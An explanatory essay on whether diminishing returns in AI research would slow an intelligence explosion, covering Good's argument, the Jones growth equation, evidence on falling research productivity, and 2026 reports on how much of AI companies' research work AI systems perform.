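# Would Diminishing Returns in AI Research Slow an Intelligence Explosion?

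## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keeps accelerating because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ people to do this research, but already give part of it to their AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists some early and minor cases: AI has found better procedures for training neural networks (the programs behind today's AI), designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. If AI takes over the rest of the work, each improvement could speed up the search for the next.

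An AI system that can do AI research might spend a year finding an improvement that doubles its research productivity. If the next improvement of that size took the same amount of work, the system would find it in six months, but it will probably take more work. If it takes one and a half times the work, the system needs nine months, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times the work, the system needs eighteen months, and progress slows down. Returns diminish in both cases, so showing that improvements get harder to find is not enough to show that progress will slow. Progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the research effort that AI itself supplies.

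### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good named the "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

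This establishes an ability and leaves out its price. A machine that can design a better machine might need a week to do it or a century, and Good gave no reason why the effort should stay the same, or fall, from one generation to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply to him on exactly this point: the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop turns into a bottleneck. Nor does the loop itself prove much. Positive feedback loops are common, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate events. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.)

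The hidden assumption is easy to see in a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, who later marked the article obsolete. Computing speed, he wrote, doubles every two years of work. Once AI systems do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, then six months, then three, and the infinite series is over within four years. The argument assumes that every doubling requires the same two years of thinking.

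The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He notes that it might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Even if gains kept halving like this forever, they would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent in total.

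Chalmers thought a 10 per cent gain would more likely lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Both objections seem right, but they only remove a reason to expect the thesis to hold, and don't show that returns fall fast enough to stop an explosion.

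### How developers build a model, and two ways to improve it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers produce it in a training run, in which computers feed the network enormous amounts of text and other data and, after each batch, automatically adjust the numbers to make its predictions slightly better. A large run can use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer can then run the model, which means giving it an input and letting it calculate an output. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes.

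Researchers test changes in smaller training runs before committing to a large one, and these smaller runs use most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments, in the broad sense of training that did not directly shape a public product.

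An AI researcher is a trained model being run, so once AI systems do research, running them will also use the same chips. This is also why research effort could grow so quickly. To add a thousand AI researchers, a company needs only the chips to run more copies, or a way to run more copies on the chips it has, whereas it would have to find and hire a thousand human researchers.

Improving hardware means making better chips, or more of them. Improving software means changing how developers build, train or run models so that the same chips achieve more. Researchers usually measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching the same performance takes half the compute. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and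 2026. The word "algorithmic" may be slightly misleading, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better training data.

The two kinds of improvement take effect at very different speeds. A company can use a better training method on all its chips as soon as it has the code, but a better chip design has no effect until the new chips have been made, installed and powered. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, which better methods would drive while the stock of chips stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes it as a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. Companies do keep buying chips in practice, but leaving out that growth helps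 show whether the software loop could sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up without any increase in such outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Many models produce that result, but Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects it to happen. Such a model can describe a long stretch of growth well and still become inaccurate before the point where it predicts infinite capabilities.

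Having more researchers is also different from having better ones. Ord points out that much of the recent modelling assumes AI systems improve only their efficiency, so that the same chips do more work of the same quality. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Gains in intelligence are harder to model because there is no agreed scale for measuring them.

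### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the disagreement is mostly about how long it would take. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years.

A discontinuity, by contrast, is what AI Impacts, a research project on the history of technological progress, calls a single advance that lifts some measure well above its earlier trend. The project measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same gain. In computer chess, for example, it counts a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress.

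Very fast growth need not contain any such jump. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles in twelve months, then in eleven, then in ten, and so on until a doubling takes one month. After six and a half years the measure has risen about four-thousandfold, which would take twelve years if it doubled every year. The final ten months alone bring a sixteenfold increase. Someone who checked once a year would see what looked like a leap at the end, but monthly checks would reveal no single advance that caused it. AI Impacts likewise says that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step is only a little faster than the last, but that it could feel much like one to humans. Unlike a jump, a continuous acceleration can be detected while it is still slow, if anybody is measuring it. The likelihood of a real jump remains in dispute.

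### What "diminishing returns" can mean

The phrase covers at least three effects, and they do not all do the same thing to an intelligence explosion.

The most familiar reason for diminishing returns is that people find the easy ideas first. Economists call this fishing-out. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the wait between catches grows. Drug research seems to show this pattern. By the figures Thorstad cites, a billion dollars of research (after inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, although stricter regulation probably accounts for some of that fall. Thorstad argues that fishing-out is a property of the problem rather than the researcher, so giving the research to an AI system would not remove it. That is true, but a much more capable researcher,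 or a million of them, may still find ideas faster than before.

Ord describes a stepping-on-toes effect in research, where twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. One researcher who works for ten times as long avoids this problem, because they know what they have already tried. An AI company that adds effort by running many copies of one model at once has the problem, and may have it worse than a human laboratory would if identical copies tend to have the same ideas.

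A ceiling is a point beyond which more effort yields no improvement. It differs from fishing-out, where more effort always yields some improvement, though less and less. Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI work. A kernel is a small program that tells a chip how to carry out a basic operation. If the kernels in use get 50 per cent of the performance the chip could deliver, better kernels can at most double that performance.

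How much a ceiling on AI progress matters depends on how far away it is. Growth that approaches a ceiling follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Ord points out that the steep part may cover many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before the curve flattens. People can therefore agree that AI progress must level off somewhere and still disagree widely about how much progress the next ten years will bring.

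### Why the answer may differ between activities

AI research includes many kinds of work, and there is no reason to expect these effects to be equally strong in all of them. One difference is how much time and computing power it takes to test an idea. An AI system that rewrites a kernel can time the new version in moments and try again. If it proposes a new architecture, or way of laying out the network, it may have to train a sizeable model to learn whether the change helps. Cunningham and colleagues expect, at least on first principles, that AI will give a larger boost to work where ideas are easy to test. Kernels are also their example of a low ceiling, which suggests that some of the work AI speeds up most could be among the first to run out of room for improvement.

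The activities also depend on one another. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes with equal costs, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and stays there until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress accelerates for a while, which could easily be mistaken for the start of an explosion, before the unimproved process slows it. Tadepalli treats the share of research tasks that AI can perform separately from its efficiency at those tasks for much the same reason, since the tasks that still need people limit the gains from efficiency alone.

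Improving chips takes physical work as well as thinking. Better hardware needs mines, manufacturing plants, specialised equipment and a great deal of electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Here a shortage of ideas may matter less than the time it takes to act on them. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop, from one AI system to its improved successor, the generation time. If the loop required building a new factory, the generation time would be years, however good the designers were.

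## What an AI system doing AI research would work on

An AI system that took over AI research would have to do several jobs. O*NET, the American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, is too vague to help much in listing them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a separate list for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks, some as specific as monitoring a training run for problems. For the question of where returns diminish, the work can be grouped into choosing questions, proposing changes to models, writing code, preparing data, running experiments and judging results.

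### From a question to a result

Researchers choose a question based on earlier results, other people's papers and some idea of what the company needs. They look for one that seems worth spending compute on, such as whether a model learns more from the same text if it sees the easier passages first. Nobody can check this choice quickly. Researchers may have to finish the project to find out whether the question was a good one, and even then they don't learn what the rejected questions would have yielded. Skill in choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue is called research taste.

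Somebody then has to turn the question into a specific change to the architecture or the training method. In the example, this could be a rule for ranking passages by difficulty and a schedule for moving from easy to hard. To test the change, researchers train one model with it and one without. This takes fairly little compute if the models are small, but what helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on this point unclear. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but they may learn little about the largest models this way.

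Programmers write code to carry out the plan, starting from the company's existing programs. They can write automatic tests, which run the code on cases with known answers, so many mistakes show up within seconds. Speeding up existing code is also easy to check, because the new version only has to give the same answers in less time. It takes longer to find out whether other people can understand the code and build on it.

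The experiment also needs data. Developers take a large collection of text, clean it and sort it by difficulty. They also prepare training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model acts, receives a score and learns from it. One environment might present a faulty program and give a point if the model's repaired version passes its tests. Looking at samples is enough to spot garbled text or a broken scoring rule, but finding out whether the data produce a better model requires training one.

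Running the experiment requires the code, the data and chips, and produces a trained model and a record of measurements. Staff watch the run, and when it fails they find out what went wrong and restart it. Crashes and successful repairs are both obvious, because the run either stops or continues. An error that only makes the model slightly worse is much harder to notice.

Finally, someone has to interpret the measurements. The model that saw easy passages first might have scored higher by luck, or because the sorting removed bad text. To rule out these explanations, researchers must repeat the run or design a new one, so checking an interpretation can take more resources than the original experiment.

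Human researchers also spend time reading and communicating. AI systems might need to do some of this less, and Epoch AI suggests that they may not need memos summarising results if they can share information in other ways. It adds that AI might also make progress in ways that are nothing like current research, in which case a list of what people do today would leave out the important work.

### What researchers expected AI to take over

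For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and which parts of it AI might automate. He also showed them examples of tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, without a person directing each one. In one test the agent had to program a variant of a standard model component, and in another it had to fix faulty code for chips. Six of the eight thought that an agent able to solve such tests could automate a significant part of AI research. Two objected that real research is harder and more open-ended.

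All eight participants expected AI to be useful over the following five years mainly for implementation, such as coding and debugging. They thought choosing research directions and analyzing results would be harder to automate, because both require deep reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Choosing directions takes relatively little of a researcher's time but greatly affects whether a project succeeds. Participants disagreed about how hard it would be to automate the detailed planning of experiments, partly because they had different views of how formulaic it is.

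They also disagreed about the pace. Two participants expected that within five years agents would write and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate at least half of their work. Two others expected modest effects, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper bound. In a larger survey that Owen cites, more than half of respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, but individual predictions ranged from years to centuries, and the answers depended on the question's wording.

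Eight people can't represent a whole field, and Owen showed them tests of engineering, which may have steered the conversation towards it. Still, their predictions are specific enough to compare with what happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, although large gaps remain in choosing goals. By this account, one company reached in under two years roughly what the most optimistic participants expected in five. The participants seem to have been right about the order in which AI would take over the work but mostly too cautious about the speed.

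An August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic also fits the predicted order. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* lists debugging and understanding code as their most common uses of Claude. They reported using it in 60 per cent of their work. However, 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude's help was on tasks they would not otherwise have done, so AI was adding work as well as replacing human effort.

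### Does cheap checking decide where AI helps first?

Owen gives a reason to expect early automation of debugging: a fix is easy to verify, so the system that proposes it doesn't have to be very reliable. The same reasoning supports Cunningham and colleagues' more general expectation that AI will help most where ideas are easy to test. Suppose one in fifty of an AI system's proposals works. If checking a proposal takes a minute, the system will find a good one in about fifty minutes on average, but if checking takes a day, it will need about fifty days, or enough chips to run many checks at once.

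Fast automated checks also help developers improve the systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed. This training needs a very large number of attempts, so it works best where a computer can mark each one quickly.

If the argument is right, AI should speed up the code that runs a trained model well before it finds better architectures, because testing an architecture fairly may require training new models of several sizes.

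The best evidence for the argument that AI will first automate work that is easy to check comes from making code faster. Owen's participants had mixed opinions about whether AI would be able to do this, while the argument implies that it would be among the first tasks to be automated. By April 2026, Claude was far better than a skilled human at speeding up a small training program, in a test that Anthropic can score automatically.

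Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, work that Owen's participants had considered hard to automate. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always find out whether an idea had helped.

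This suggests that a quick check can make even creative research easier to automate. The experiment also shows the limits of such a check, because the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic offers to customers. The agents could quickly measure success on the small problem, but they had no equally quick way to measure what the researchers ultimately cared about. For most architecture research, finding a small test that predicts large-scale results is a substantial part of the problem.

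AI has also improved on tasks that have no automatic check. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researchers' choices left room for improvement, so the results don't show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

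An AI system can still fail at a task when its answers are easy to check. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-6, a 2026 model from OpenAI, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, although experienced researchers can complete them in hours or days. Trying many repairs works only if one of them is right, and the system may never think of the right repair for a subtle fault.

AI may look most advanced at work that is easy to check partly because that work is also easy to measure. Epoch AI calls this streetlighting, after the habit of searching where the light is best. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave a similar warning when it examined progress at Anthropic in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that its main index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement.

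Estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work don't show a very large difference between engineering and other work. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a guess of about 1.55 times for labour at Anthropic overall and about 1.75 times for research engineering. The larger speedup in engineering fits the argument, but Redwood says it has low confidence in the numbers.

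Whether an activity's results can be checked quickly therefore seems a better guide to where AI helps first than to where it will stop helping. An activity without a quick check may just take longer to automate, but it may also remain a problem for much longer. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI becomes very good at particular kinds of optimisation but does not improve at every kind of algorithmic work that further progress needs.

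### How much work the companies have handed over

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, when it introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works on its own. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.

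According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so collaboration was still far more common than leadership. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. To reach AL5, a system would have to identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person's help.

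Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. A percentage of all the work doesn't show how much each part matters, and a decision that takes an hour can determine what fifty people do for a month. Owen's participants described choosing research directions as work that takes little time and has a large effect. The index could therefore rise a long way before AI took over the decisions that matter most.

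The ratings also depend a good deal on judgement, and Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective". According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that letting AI systems evaluate work done by AI is risky. Judgement alone probably can't explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but the exact share is less reliable than the upward direction.

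OpenAI also reported on its efforts to automate research that month, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The company had set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It also says it is making strong progress towards a model that can itself advance AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

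Both companies were assessing themselves, sometimes with little evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release. Benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, can't provide the missing information on their own, since they may not reflect what happens in a real company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies also track measures such as how much of their research spending goes to capital.

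Employees' impressions vary too much to settle the matter. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research guessed it was much lower. By October, employees in informal Slack polls put the gain from the latest internal model as high as twelve times. Infobae reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

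METR, which had unusually good access for an outside group, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, although METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

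This supports the general picture in Anthropic's index, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

AI has also taken over some research activities more than others. At Anthropic, it writes most of the code, while people direct and review its work. It can fix difficult faults too. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take a person two to three days. AI's share of data preparation is harder to assess. Owen notes that developers were already training leading models on AI-generated data in 2024, but that doesn't show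 how much of the choosing and checking they had handed over. People still make most of the decisions about which questions to pursue and which results to trust.

Diminishing returns probably take different forms in these activities. Code can't get any faster once it makes full use of the chip, and experiments can't run any more smoothly once no run fails and no chip sits idle. Better judgement has a limit too, since even a perfect judge can't learn more from an experiment than its measurements contain. Changes to training methods and data are more likely to suffer from fishing-out. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Stepping-on-toes may be the greater danger in choosing questions, because a thousand copies of one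 model could all favour the same few ideas. These are inferences from how the work is done, since few direct measurements of the individual activities exist.

| Activity | Cost of checking success | Degree of automation in 2026 | Most likely kind of diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Very high: often a whole project | Low: AI makes suggestions, people decide | Stepping-on-toes |
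| Proposing changes to architectures and training methods | Low in small runs, high at full scale | Partial: AI can design experiments when people supply the problem and the scoring | Fishing-out |
| Writing and speeding up code | Low: often seconds or minutes | High: AI writes most code, people direct and review | Ceiling, especially for speed |
| Preparing data and training environments | Low for obvious faults, high for the effect on a model | Partial: AI generates some data, but measurements are scarce | Fishing-out |
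| Running and debugging experiments | Low for crashes, high for hidden errors | Fairly high: AI repairs many faults but still fails at some | Ceiling |
| Judging results | High: repeated or larger runs | Low to partial: AI assists, people decide what to trust | Ceiling set by the information in the experiment |

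## When diminishing returns stop an acceleration, and when they do not

If AI systems do the research, fishing-out and stepping-on-toes slow progress down while a growing supply of AI researchers speeds it up. Most attempts to compare these effects start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised to model economic growth. In the growth models of the early 1990s, an economy's growth rate was proportional to the amount of research in it, so growth should have kept accelerating as a growing population supplied more researchers. Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the records of industrialised economies contradict this, and he changed the model so that ideas could get harder to find.

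### The Jones equation

Applied to AI software, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and R is research effort. The constant δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. It affects how fast progress happens but not whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The exponent λ (lambda) stands for stepping-on-toes. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about one and a half times as much. The number β (beta) stands for fishing-out, and any value above zero means that ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

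(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays constant, A is the only quantity on the right-hand side that changes. For any β above zero, the growth rate then falls as A rises, though it never reaches zero. With β at 0.5, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples, and each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

Growth can stay steady only if effort keeps rising, so that R^λ grows as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research, r. In Jones's model, the additional researchers come from outside the research process, so an economy's long-run growth rate depends on how fast its population grows.

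### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips stays the same. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. Ord writes this as research labour being equal to compute multiplied by efficiency. With compute fixed, R is proportional to A, and putting A in place of R gives:

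(dA/dt)/A = k A^(λ−β)

The constant k combines δ with the number of chips. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without outside help. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r is greater than one.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates the same threshold with a toy model that uses no exponents. In the model, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress slows if the next doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last and speeds up if it takes less than twice as much. The value of r is about 0.6 if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes one and a half times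 as much.

Values closer to one have less dramatic effects. Take β as 0.5 and count the time needed for the first doubling of A as one period. Ten doublings make A 1,024 times as large, and the time they take depends on λ:

| λ | r | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth doubling | Work for the tenth doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | about 7.5 periods | 0.54 periods | about 274 times |
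| 0.5 | 1 | 10 periods | 1 period | 512 times |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | about 13.9 periods | 1.87 periods | about 955 times |

The top row has both kinds of diminishing returns, since λ is below one and β is above zero. The tenth doubling takes 274 times as much work as the first. But by then there are at least 512 times as many researchers, so they finish it in about half the time the first took. If every later doubling followed this pattern, A would become infinite after about 15 periods.

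The three cases are also hard to tell apart at the start. The first two doublings take 1.93 periods if r is 1.2 and 2.07 periods if r is 0.8. Given the usual measurement error, someone who had seen only those two doublings could not tell whether an explosion had begun.

Progress can still be fast when r is below one. Forethought considers a case where the first doubling takes one month and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of 0.7. AI software would still become about thirty times better in a bit under a year. r determines whether progress speeds up, but its initial speed depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run and how good those researchers are.

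### Evidence from farms and hospitals

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from other parts of the economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate in an industry, or in the whole economy, divided by the effective number of researchers. If a hundred researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year and it later takes two hundred to do the same, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling sharply in every area they examined, including computer chips, while research effort rose.

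Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) uses an r of about 0.32 from this work for the American economy as a whole. At that value, the economy needs almost nine times as much research effort to double its productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

In agriculture, research effort grew between threefold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and the measure, according to a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Research productivity fell by about 4 to 6 per cent a year on average, and a fall of 5 per cent a year halves it in less than fourteen years.

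For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared spending on new drugs with life expectancy. They also compared the number of publications and clinical trials on cancer with falls in patients' death rates. Here too, more research produced less progress. But for some diseases, including breast cancer, ideas may have become easier to find before they became harder.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers that year, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that can raise productivity for many years and also loses value over time. The delay between research and its benefits probably can't explain the whole decline in measured research productivity. If the number of researchers rises at a steady rate, a fixed delay lowers the measure by the same proportion every year, so it doesn't create a downward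 trend. The loss of old knowledge is a stronger objection. When a fungus overcomes the defences of a wheat variety, breeders must develop a replacement just to maintain yields, and their work counts as unproductive research even if good ideas are no harder to find. This makes the exact rates of decline uncertain but is unlikely to reverse the general pattern.

Even if every figure is right, falling research productivity doesn't settle what would happen in AI, because better AI software would itself add to the supply of AI researchers. Farms, hospitals and universities have to train and pay people to get more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as two separate feedback loops. In the first, existing discoveries directly affect how easy it is to make new ones. The strength of this loop, 1−β, is below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so growth there fades unless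 effort rises. In the second, better AI does more research. If effort rises in proportion to A, this adds λ to the total, which can then exceed one.

Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, would fall even during an intelligence explosion, so a fall in that measure alone would not show that research was failing. In the example with r at 1.2, the growth rate has doubled by the end of the tenth doubling, but there are 1,024 times as many researchers, so growth per researcher is 1/512 of what it was at the start.

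The size of the decline still matters. If AI software had the same r as the American economy, 0.32, it would be far below the threshold. Even with no duplication of work (λ equal to one), each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, and a software intelligence explosion would end almost immediately. The evidence from farms and hospitals makes low values of r seem plausible for research in general, but it does not measure AI research, and existing estimates for software vary widely.

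A low r would not rule out every kind of acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can do people's work, so that extra output can pay for more machines and AI workers, which then produce more output. Let b be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines and AI workers grows by 1 per cent. Growth in their model accelerates if r plus b is greater than one. With r at 0.32, b has to be above 0.68, and it would be 1 if doubling all the machines and AI workers doubled output. This kind of acceleration requires a growing stock of hardware, so r must still exceed one for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

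### Halving gains and the complexity brake

Some critics have concluded directly from diminishing returns that there will be no explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) uses the same kind of example as Chalmers, in which each generation gains only half as much as the one before. He writes that such a system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. This is correct if the first gain is 50 per cent, because the gains are then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the starting level, which add up to one.

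This conclusion depends entirely on the gains halving each time. Suppose instead that they are a half, a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so the system eventually passes any level of intelligence. It doubles its original level after three generations but needs more than twelve thousand to reach ten times that level, which is hardly an explosion unless the generations become very short. Whether the total of shrinking gains has a limit therefore depends on how fast they shrink, which is the point in dispute.

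Walsh's pattern is more pessimistic than anything the Jones equation can produce. In the Jones equation, with a fixed number of researchers and a very large β, A rises extremely slowly but eventually passes every level. If gains instead halve with each generation, as in Walsh's pattern, the system approaches a ceiling. Walsh does not measure where that ceiling is.

His evidence is that AI systems have usually improved quickly at first and then become much harder to improve. This may describe individual methods well, but researchers can switch to new methods when an old one stops improving. The 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2 does not look like a series in which each gain is half the previous one. It doesn't show that r is above one either, because companies were also putting far more people and compute into the search for better methods.

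Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a multiplication. His limit also depends on the scale. If a scale goes up by one each time a system's efficiency doubles, a system that moves from 10 to 20 has doubled its score but become 1,024 times as efficient. "Never more than a doubling" could therefore be a severe limit or hardly a limit at all.

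Walsh also quotes a 2011 article on the "complexity brake" by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves. Allen and Greaves argue that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The two expected this to slow progress towards understanding cognition. Walsh adds that the problems an AI system must solve to become more intelligent may get harder faster than the system improves.

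This argument explains well why β might be above zero, but it doesn't give a value for β, and without one we can't tell whether difficulty would grow faster than research effort. It is also about understanding natural systems, which may not be necessary for building AI. Walsh writes that the impressive advances of his time came largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, and neither required a theory of the human mind. Some of the difficulty may be specific to people. A person needs years to learn a specialism, but once a model has learned it, every copy of the model has it too. Allen, Greaves and Walsh may still be right that difficulty will grow faster than effort in AI research, but they assume the rate at which returns decline, which is what the dispute is about.

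### What the threshold takes for granted

The Jones equation makes the dispute precise, but it is not an established law of AI research. It usually treats λ and β as constants, an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues avoid. The medical evidence suggests that this assumption can be wrong, since ideas in some fields seem to get easier to find before they get harder.

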